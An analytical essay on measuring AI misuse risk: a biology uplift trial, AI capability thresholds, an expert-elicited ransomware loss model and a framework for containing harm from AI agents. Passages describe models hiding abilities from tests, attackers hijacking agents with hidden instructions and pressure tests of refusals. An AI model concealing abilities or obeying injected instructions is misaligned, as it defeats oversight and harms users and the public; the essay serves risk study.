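A search that finds nothing is some evidence of absence, and a better search gives stronger evidence. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden ability, and that a test finds it in 90 of them and never raises a false alarm. The test clears 910 models, of which 10 have the ability. The chance that a model has it was 10 percent before the test and is about 1 percent after a clean result. If the test finds only 30 of the 100, it clears 970 models, of which 70 have the ability, and the chance after a clean result is still about 7 percent.

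The experiments give some reason for optimism about the first case, at least when the tester can train the model on good examples of the right task. But researchers know the detection rate only for models they locked themselves, and they have no comparable sample of naturally hidden abilities. A bank can check how much credit borrowers had left to draw when they defaulted, but no one has a record of an ability that no test or user has brought out, so testers cannot count how many such abilities they have missed.

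## A biology trial and a cyber loss model: two attempts to get from capability to harm

Even a complete list of a model's abilities would not show how much harm to expect from it. Bank regulators have a similar problem, because unemployment is not itself a loss to a bank, but they can look up how many borrowers defaulted in past recessions. AI evaluators have to get from what a model can do to how much more damage people would cause with its help, an increase researchers call uplift. One group has tried to measure uplift in a laboratory, and another has tried to estimate it by questioning experts.

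### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

AI models do better than experts on some written biology tests, so people worry that a model could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

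A statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally stop dangerous requests. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance so that they could not switch to a more striking one later.

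The trial had five tasks, which together model how someone could build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

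Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

### What nine completions can show

Nine completions are too few to show that the models were useless. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 percent and the result would have seemed to favour AI. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

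Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

The separate tasks give some evidence that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 2.5 percent of the time. But the researchers compared several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one result like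 this would not be very surprising even if AI made no difference.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the count implies because the steps are not independent, since someone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. The AI group's lead still suggests that the models helped people get started.

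The researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between participants, and it uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 out of 100 beginners would complete such a task on their own, about 43 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 22 to 79. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all.

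The 1.42 is a post-hoc estimate, from an analysis the researchers chose after the trial had produced so few completions. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled results. In the same model, the estimated effect on the core sequence of three tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would overstate that estimate, giving an almost threefold effect. The estimate for the sequence may be lower because slightly fewer people in the AI group finished the DNA assembly.

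The upper limit is probably the most useful figure. It is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not multiply beginners' chances fivefold on a typical task. Narrowing the interval would take many more participants. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from 6.6 percent. This trial already took about 22,000 hours of participants' time in the laboratory, whereas banks get default data from their ordinary lending.

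### Why the test scores were a poor guide

Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) estimated that 12 percent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27 percent with it. That would have been about 9 and 21 people in groups of this size, but only 5 and 4 did. The trial does not refute the predicted effect, slightly more than a doubling, because it is still within the trial's interval. But the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be. The researchers overestimated the difficulty of growing cells, which more people managed than they had expected.

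Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. One is that experts write the tests, in technical language. An expert may notice when a model gives a wrong answer, while a beginner may not know enough to doubt it or to ask a better question. The DNA assembly task fits this explanation. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

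Some of the required knowledge is also easier to show than to describe, such as how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But if poor use were the main problem, we might expect the heavier users to have done better, and they were not clearly better at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because people who were struggling may have asked for help more often.

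The trial also differs from a real attempt to make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so completing them would not show that someone could make a weapon alone. But a determined person could spend more than eight weeks on the work and use newer models or specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. An estimate of AI uplift may also be out of date by the time researchers publish it, whereas OFHEO's model of mortgage defaults failed with parameters about a decade old.

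### How Anthropic applies its biological thresholds

Developers release new models too often to run an eight-week trial on each one, so they rely on quicker tests and judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making existing weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

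Bengio and colleagues report that some of the precautionary safeguards of 2025 were for models whose tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. The trial does not contradict those precautions. It found no significant difference in completions, but its upper limit of 2.62 means that it could not rule out meaningful help either.

CB-2 is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, puts both below the threshold but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so such help is not enough to cross the threshold.

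The wording of the threshold partly explains this. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic rewrote the definition in version 3.3 of its safety policy. The earlier version covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but a model that greatly helps a team of experts without replacing its best specialist falls short of the new wording and might have met the old one.

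Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, the company used both automated tests and tests run by people, and looked at whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The review points out that the judgement depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Tests with people are closer to what the threshold is about, as the laboratory trial suggests, but they are slow and would be hard for outsiders to repeat.

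### A ransomware scenario in four numbers

Instead of placing a model above or below a threshold, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, have tried to calculate the harm itself, for cyberattacks. They set out their general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each kind they estimate four factors and multiply them:

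Expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The most detailed scenario is ransomware against smaller companies. A gang of about ten people finds a company that hasn't fixed a known flaw in its public-facing software. The gang gets in, copies confidential files, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom to unlock them and keep the copies private. The victims have 75 to 250 employees, and the gang hopes for an average ransom of around $100,000. The first version of the calculation assumes the gang gets no help from AI.

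Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by starting with the criminal businesses that rent out ransomware. They assume that the three largest have 150 client groups each and that five others have 50 each, for a total of 700. They then assume that about 200 of these groups are gangs of ten, that 40 percent of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40 percent of the gangs still left both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

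Some of these inputs come from data. The 29 percent is from a report by the security company Sophos, and the 150 is loosely based on LockBit, a ransomware business that had about 190 client groups at its peak. The share of groups that are gangs of ten is a guess. Sources disagree on the share that both steal and encrypt files. Some find data theft in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware attacks, but those figures include gangs that steal files without encrypting them, so the researchers chose a source that gave about 40 percent.

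They estimate the number of attempts per gang in three ways:

- Six members working full time could start six attacks a week. The researchers thought this was more than such a small gang could organise, so they halved it, which gives about 150 a year.
- Past cases suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a gang of ten makes about 350 attempts.
- A gang that wants a ransom every month to keep its members motivated would need about 400 attempts.

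They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500, and gave the first method the most weight. Published counts of attempts were of little use. One source puts the number of ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million, or about 500 a day for every ransomware criminal, but it may count each email or automated scan as an attempt.

To succeed, the gang has to complete a series of steps. The table below gives the probability that a gang without useful AI completes each step, assuming it has completed the previous one. The table omits two preparatory steps because the researchers assume they always succeed.

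| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find valuable files and backups | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other computers | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep contact with the malicious code | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
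| Encrypt the originals | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the first nine steps gives a 6.4 percent chance that the technical part of an attack succeeds. The chance that it succeeds and the victim pays is 1.9 percent. Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year would collect about 38 ransoms, or $3.8 million if each victim pays $100,000. This is a rough version of the calculation, and it leaves out most of the harm, such as the cost of rebuilding systems at companies that refuse to pay and the days of work lost even at companies that do.

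The inputs depend on one another. The second estimate of attempts assumed that 10 percent succeed technically. With the 6.4 percent from the table, the same method would give about 550 attempts per gang instead of 350, and 550 is above the researchers' range. Public data on how often each step succeeds are rare, because criminals do not publish their failures and many victims do not disclose attacks. A single outside expert reviewed the figures for each scenario.

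The ranges matter more than the central figure. The ten steps and two counts imply anywhere from one ransom about every 80 years, if every input is at its low value, to about 4,300 a year, if every input is at its high value. All twelve inputs are very unlikely to be off in the same direction, so the true uncertainty is narrower than that. The researchers run a simulation to find out how much narrower.

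### From a benchmark score to a probability

Murray and colleagues next estimate how the factors change when the gang has a capable AI model, using scores on two benchmarks as evidence of what the model can do. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and its creators recorded how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards. It has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so Murray's team made one by using a language model to order the tasks in four ways and combining the results.

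Their calculation uses the hardest task that an AI model can solve and assumes that the model can also solve every easier one. The best system they knew of on BountyBench, a version of OpenAI's Codex, didn't fit this assumption. It had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113, so the researchers treat the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed twelve of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

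No records connect benchmark scores to the success of real gangs, so the researchers approached 43 computer security experts for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. Each question had roughly this form: if the gang has unrestricted use of an AI model that can solve this task and all easier ones, what is its chance of getting into the network? The expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay between them. Ten factors and five tasks for each benchmark made 50 sets of estimates per expert. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. This was a form of Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's.

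The researchers turn each set of answers into a probability curve. For a quantity such as the number of gangs, the curve has a lower bound *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper bound *b*, and its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the bounds are 1 and 70 gangs and the most likely number is 10, the mean is 18.5. The mean is almost twice the most likely value because the curve extends much further above 10 than below it. This is one reason multiplying the most likely values, as in the rough calculation, can give a misleading expected loss.

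The simulation picks one of the experts at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss in dollars. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps that expert's opinions together. For example, if someone thinks that AI will create many more gangs and also make each gang much more effective, both opinions shape the same simulated loss.

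Because the model multiplies its four main factors, the expected loss would roughly double if AI increased each factor by only 20 percent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.1). An expert who is slightly too pessimistic about every factor will therefore overestimate the expected loss by a lot.

### Nine experts and five imitations

The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, whereas the number of gangs has no obvious limit. Their estimates of quantities also varied more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some experts whose best guess was far from everyone else's gave wide ranges, as we would hope, but others gave narrow ones. One estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which suggests the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI.

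A few very high estimates raise the average considerably. In the ransomware scenario, the experts' average expected loss with AI is higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. The average therefore gives a more alarming picture than the median, although both come from the same answers.

The study took so much expert time that Murray and colleagues ran it for only this scenario. For the other eight, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security professionals, such as a malware analyst and an expert in network defence. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

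The ransomware scenario has estimates from both the human experts and their imitations, so the two can be compared. The imitations' probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The rival models of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's mortgages produced closer results, and researchers could later compare them with actual defaults, but nobody has observed how many ransomware attacks would have happened without AI.

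In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, it reduced the loss. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the baseline curves for some factors had long upper tails, while the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the shape of the ranges the language model generated.

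The calculation also leaves out several things that could raise or lower the total. It assumes that criminals can get around any safeguards on the AI model and that companies do not improve their defences in response. It cannot easily handle a new kind of attack, because the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero still gives zero. It covers only economic losses, in dollars, so it does not address how to add deaths or psychological harm.

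### False precision and hidden judgements

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and a critic could argue that they should not have published any. An expected loss in dollars looks like the Federal Reserve's projection for a bank, even though the researchers halved one of its inputs, the weekly number of attacks, because it sounded too high. Readers may remember the figure but not its range. OFHEO's test also made precise calculations, and they misled experts.

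The researchers reply that capability thresholds involve similar judgements, which nobody writes down. To decide that a model falls short of CB-2, for example, Anthropic has to judge which parts of a weapons project the model could do and which would still require a leading specialist. An outsider who disagrees with the conclusion cannot easily tell which of these judgements to dispute. In the ransomware calculation, someone who believes there are 40 gangs rather than ten can change that number and see the expected loss quadruple. The researchers add that a developer can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to work out how much they reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

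This is a good argument for writing the judgements down, but a less convincing one for basing decisions on the total. A developer that protects a model as a precaution does not need to know how many gangs there are or what ransom they demand, so those estimates add possible errors without changing the decision. They become necessary when someone has to decide how much to spend on protection, or which of two safeguards to pay for.

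Given such choices, Murray and colleagues trust relative results more than dollar totals. If they have the wrong number of gangs in the baseline, the error affects the loss both with and without AI, and cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio is therefore unaffected by mistakes in the baseline, but it depends entirely on the experts' opinions about the effect of AI, while some data exist for the baseline.

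Experiments could replace some of those opinions. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled studies of attackers with and without AI would be better evidence than a panel of experts, but note that these studies are expensive, cannot include the intelligence services of leading states, and only measure AI systems that already exist. The biology trial was also expensive and limited to existing systems. Its forecasters' mistakes are a reason to be cautious about expert panels too.

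Ransomware gangs claim hundreds of successful attacks every month, enough to check some of the estimates. Researchers can compare the predicted number of attacks with the reported one and correct the baseline, much as OFHEO could have done with mortgage defaults. A similar calculation for biological weapons would have very few past attacks to compare with. A trial like Hong and colleagues' could supply only one of its factors, the change in the chance that an attempt succeeds.

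## Two Federal Reserve economists' argument that AI risk has no capital

Banks hold capital in reserve against losses, but even a good estimate of the expected harm from AI does not determine what anyone should hold against it. Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, have tried to adapt the bank calculation to AI and conclude that much of it carries over but that capital has no equivalent.

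Nagaraj and Lee (2026) describe *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* as preliminary and its views as only their own. Their first chapter is about a company that uses a single AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, for example by sending payments or editing records. They treat the agent as a bank would treat any model it relies on, following 2011 US guidance on how banks should check their models. The 2026 revision of that guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026).

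### Probability, severity and reach

Their formula has the same three-part form as the bank formula for the expected loss on a loan:

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Suppose an agent updates a company's customer records, and at each step there is a 0.001 chance that it wrongly overwrites them. Nagaraj and Lee call this chance the hazard, *h*. Over a session of *T* steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

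Probability of a harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T

For 100 steps this is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 percent.

Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody can undo. To undo damage, someone has to notice it in time and then repair it. If staff notice half of the errors in time and can restore the records in 80 percent of those cases, recoverability is 40 percent and the other 60 percent of the damage is permanent. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call the blast radius, is how much the agent can affect, here 10,000 records. If a harmful action spoils all of them, the expected harm is:

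9.52% × 60% × 10,000 = about 571 records

If the agent works for 200 steps before anyone checks on it, the probability rises to 18.1 percent and the expected harm to about 1,088 records. Both are slightly less than double, because a session that goes wrong in both halves counts only once. Nagaraj and Lee claim that doubling the steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when the hazard is small, but under their formula the probability less than doubles. They are still right that an agent is more likely to do harm the longer it works without a check.

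The inputs are much harder to estimate than those for a loan. Harmful actions are rare, so there is little data on the hazard, and attackers keep looking for tricks that make past frequencies useless. Nagaraj and Lee do not solve this estimation problem, which they call the central obstacle to using their framework.

### Attacks that make every factor worse

Multiplying the average probability by the average severity and reach gives the right answer only if the three vary independently. But an attacker who hijacks an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a message it reads, can both make harmful actions more likely and delay their discovery. The attacker may also get the agent to use permissions it normally doesn't use, which Nagaraj and Lee compare to undrawn credit.

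Suppose one session in ten is under attack. An ordinary session has a 2 percent chance of harm and 100 records in reach, while a session under attack has a 50 percent chance and 1,000 records. The average chance is 6.8 percent and the average reach is 190 records, so multiplying the averages gives about 13 spoiled records a session. The true average is about 52, because the higher chance of harm and the larger number of records in reach occur in the same sessions.

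Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, each with 12 steps, and assumed that 3 percent of them were under attack. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4 to 18 percent, cut recoverability from 85 to 25 percent, and multiplied reach by 2.5. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one harmful financial action therefore rose from about 5 percent to 91 percent.

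Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the simulated average was $1,775. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, or 210 times the average. Among the worst 1 percent of sessions, 98 percent were under attack.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all these parameters to illustrate the effect, so the roughly twofold error is not an estimate for any real agent. But it follows from the arithmetic that separate averages will understate the harm whenever attacks worsen all the factors together. An AI tester could avoid this mistake by assuming an attack first, as the Federal Reserve assumes a recession, but would still have to decide how strong an attack to assume.

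### Three properties of capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital works because financial losses have three properties that harm from AI agents lacks.

A bank can hold a single reserve against all its losses because it measures them in a common unit, the dollar. In one session, an AI agent might leak a customer's record, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation. Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert these harms into a common unit, and they think that choosing a conversion rate would only hide a value judgement inside a constant.

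Another is that capital absorbs losses dollar for dollar, wherever they arise. Economists call this cash invariance. If X is an uncertain loss, counted as a positive number, and ρ(X) is the capital needed to cover it, then for any fixed sum *m*:

ρ(X − m) = ρ(X) − m

If a bank needs $10 of capital and then receives $3 that reduces its loss whatever happens, it needs $7.

The operator of an AI agent relies instead on containment, which means limits on what the agent can reach or do and ways to detect and reverse its actions. These protections do not add up the way dollars do. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and a reviewer catches half of them. A second, equally good reviewer catches half of the remaining 50, which is only 25. In the simulation, adding a unit of human review reduced the 99th-percentile loss by about $4,100 when there was almost no review and by about $600 when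 there was already plenty.

The operator also cannot use one protection in place of another. For example, unused hours of review will not restore a deleted database, and a backup will not make a leaked password secret again. This part of the argument seems right, and it would hold even if everyone agreed on how to measure harm in dollars.

The last property is reversibility. Nagaraj and Lee point out that later gains can make up for a financial loss, but nobody can take back a stolen dataset or undo some kinds of damage to infrastructure. They see no use for a reserve against such harm and conclude that the operator has to prevent it.

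### A set of acceptable protections

If there is no common unit, a regulator cannot ask for a single amount of protection. Nagaraj and Lee propose a limit for each type of harm. The result of their calculation is the set of all combinations of protections that keep the agent within every limit:

Acceptable set = {c : X(c) is within every limit}

Here *c* is a combination of protections, such as a level of human review and a level of reversibility, and X(c) is the harm that remains with those protections in place. The company can then choose the cheapest combination in the set.

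In the economists' simulation, levels of review and reversibility each ranged from 0 to 3, and 53 percent of the combinations were acceptable. No combination with a review level below about 1 was acceptable, however much reversibility the company added, because some of the simulated harm came from payments that nobody could reverse. When the attacker was one and a half times as strong, the acceptable share fell to 38 percent.

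An attack takes the place of the recession in a bank stress test. Nagaraj and Lee judge each possible attack by the effort it would require, since a sensible attacker wants the most damage for the least effort. They fixed one combination of protections and tried several attacks on it. A moderate increase in all the factors at once broke every limit, by between 1.5 and 2.3 times, and they consider this coordinated campaign the most realistic threat. But they leave it out when they later calculate the cheapest acceptable combination, because it requires more effort than their cut-off allows. Their answer therefore depends on the choice of scenario, as OFHEO's did.

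Some companies already judge protections in combination. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining isolated test environments, monitoring and blocking safeguards, in a mix that changes as a model moves from research to public release. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards is unacceptable. The company reviews that risk separately for each category, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and makes a holistic judgement. It can therefore decide without calculating a total, but an outsider cannot recalculate the decision as Morgan Stanley could recalculate its buffer.

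### The case for prevention

Nagaraj and Lee's main theorem is that review and reversibility can be insufficient at any price. To see why, suppose an agent makes an irreversible payment of at least $50,000 in 6 out of every 1,000 sessions and loses nothing in the others. The tenth-worst session then has no loss, so a company that looks only at the 99th percentile sees no problem. But the worst ten sessions together lose at least $300,000, so the average loss over the worst 1 percent, called the expected shortfall, is at least $30,000.

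The general formula for the lowest expected shortfall that the company can reach without prevention is:

Expected shortfall ≥ θ × p / (1 − τ)

Here θ is the smallest catastrophic loss, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in a session, and 1 − τ is the share of sessions that count as the worst, in this case 1 percent. If *p* is larger than 1 − τ, the bound is θ. With Nagaraj and Lee's parameters, the bound is $29,708, compared with a limit of $2,500. The company cannot meet the limit by adding review or reversibility. It has to make most of these payments impossible, for example by denying the agent permission to send them. In the cheapest solution, prevention removes about 99 percent of the catastrophic harm, even though it costs four times as much per unit as review.

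The theorem assumes that neither review nor reversibility affects catastrophic harm, so its conclusion is close to its premise. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can stop some of the payments, the bound shrinks in proportion. In their earlier simulation, a reviewer who examines a harmful action blocks it 90 percent of the time. If reviewers blocked 90 percent of all catastrophic payments, the bound would fall to about $3,000. At 92 percent it would be below the limit, and the theorem would no longer show that prevention is necessary. But many of the simulated catastrophes are much larger than $50,000, so reviewers would have to stop more than 98 percent of the payments to bring the bound below the limit.

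The line between review and prevention is also unclear. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if a company sends irreversible payments through a separate process with its own authorisation, but a person who must approve each payment before it leaves the bank might be doing either. The useful advice in the theorem is to put a check before an irreversible action instead of after, and to find out how reliably the check works.

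Even a small chance of catastrophe per session can produce many catastrophes when an agent works at scale. In the simulation, review alone could not reduce the chance of an unblocked catastrophe below about 0.00066 per session. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a year would expect about 660 unblocked catastrophes annually. A seemingly strict limit of one in a thousand sessions would allow 1,000.

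### Whether dollars and deaths can share a unit

People do trade money against deaths. A government deciding which dangerous road junctions to rebuild has to compare the cost with the number of lives it expects to save, and it leaves some junctions as they are. Its decisions imply an exchange rate between money and lives, even if it may prefer not to state one.

Nagaraj and Lee's separate limits also contain the value judgement that they wanted to keep out of a constant. In their worked solution, allowing one more unit of data exposure would reduce containment cost by 0.48 units, and allowing one more unit of compliance breaches would reduce it by 0.30. If a company's managers think both limits are right, they are treating a unit of data exposure as about 1.6 times as bad as a unit of compliance breaches.

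OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold, which includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company applied the *Preparedness Framework* to Astra in September 2026. OpenAI was already rewriting its rules by then, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

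If we read these definitions as exchange rates between deaths and dollars, the second implies $20 million per death. The first is vaguer, but 2,000 people and $200 billion would imply $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. OpenAI probably did not intend either figure. Each definition sets separate thresholds for casualties and financial losses, and OpenAI gives no rule for adding the two together. An incident with 30 deaths and $600 million in losses falls below both thresholds in the second definition. At $20 million per death, it would count as a $1.2 billion loss and exceed the financial threshold.

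So a common unit is possible, but someone has to choose the exchange rate and defend it. Banks rarely have to make this choice because their losses are already in money, and the ransomware estimates didn't require it because they covered only economic losses.

### Scores for ability and scores for danger

Another candidate for a common unit is a score for the model itself, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for a model's general ability. Such an index can show that one model is more capable than another even if testers used partly different benchmarks for the two. But like the compute-equivalent gain, it measures ability, not harm. A model might gain points by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to a criminal. Two copies of the same model would also have the same ability but pose different risks if only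 one had safeguards.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores danger more directly, but it needs several units to do so. It tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring each model's knowledge, whether it keeps refusing under pressure, and how useful its answers are to an attacker when it complies. Each model receives four numbers.

| Score | How the researchers measure it | Unit | A higher score means |
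|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,773 multiple-choice questions | Logits | More danger |
| Defence | Five rounds of pressure in each of 298 scenarios | 0 to 100 points | Less danger |
| Non-compliance | Share of 200 harmful requests that get no useful answer | Percent | Less danger |
| Severity | How usable the other answers are | 0 to 100 points | More danger |

A logit is a unit on a scale that has room for both the difficulty of questions and the ability of models. On a question with four options, the chance of a correct answer is:

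Chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model one logit more able has about an 80 percent chance. This puts thousands of different questions on one scale, but the scale measures only knowledge.

Jin and colleagues compare the four scores separately, because the sum of a logit, a percentage and a number of points would be meaningless. The scores also rank the models differently. Knowledge, defence and severity are only weakly to moderately correlated across the 12 models, though the small sample makes these correlations uncertain. Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in defence. Defence scores range from 60.2 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for two versions of Claude Opus, and a single combined score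 would clearly hide such differences.

The researchers do multiply two of the scores to get a composite that they call expected harm:

Expected harm = (1 − non-compliance rate) × severity

Suppose one model refuses 80 percent of requests and answers the rest with a severity of 50, while another refuses nothing and answers with a severity of 10. Both have an expected harm of 10 points. But an attacker who can keep asking would prefer the first, because one detailed answer may be more useful than any number of vague ones. Jin and colleagues note that this composite score is a true expectation only if severity points are proportional to harm, and that even then it would not be a probability of real-world harm.

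The points are also uncertain. A language model awarded them, and its scores were about 24 points higher for defence and 18 points higher for severity than those of three human experts. It ranked the answers in a similar order to the experts, so the researchers use its scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

A calculation can combine different units if each factor has a defined role in producing the loss. The bank formula multiplies a probability by a percentage and a sum of money to get a loss in dollars. FUSE has no equivalent of the sum of money, so turning its scores into expected harm would require adding estimates like those in the ransomware calculation, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack.

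### Losses that the company does not bear

The irreversible harm in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation is a payment, typically of about $80,000, that the company cannot get back. This is an odd example for an argument against capital, because a bank often cannot get its money back from a borrower who defaults either, and its capital exists to absorb that loss. The company can likewise cover the payment with other money. Nagaraj and Lee's argument is much stronger for a death, or for the release of somebody's medical records, because no payment restores what the person lost.

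Nagaraj and Lee do calculate a dollar reserve for recoverable financial losses. A single agent needs $2,245. For 256 agents whose failures are independent, the reserve drops to $153 per agent, because only a few are likely to fail at once. If all 256 use the same underlying model, the reserve is $782 per agent, because one successful trick can work on many of them. These figures are illustrative, but a company could hold such a reserve the way a bank holds capital.

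Bank failures can also do irreversible harm. A business that loses its credit may close for good, and its employees may lose their homes. Bank capital cannot repair this damage, but it makes the damage less likely, because a bank with more capital can lose more on its loans before it fails. Since capital both absorbs the bank's own losses and helps prevent harm to others, Nagaraj and Lee draw too sharp a contrast between absorbing harm and preventing it.

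Bank capital can protect outsiders because much of the harm to them comes through the bank's failure. A regulator who calculates the bank's own losses therefore learns something about the danger to the public. Harm from AI need not pass through the developer's finances. If a criminal used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer might stay solvent, and the damage could be the same whether the developer had a huge reserve or none. This difference in who bears the loss is a better reason to doubt that AI has an equivalent of capital than the claim that money is reversible.

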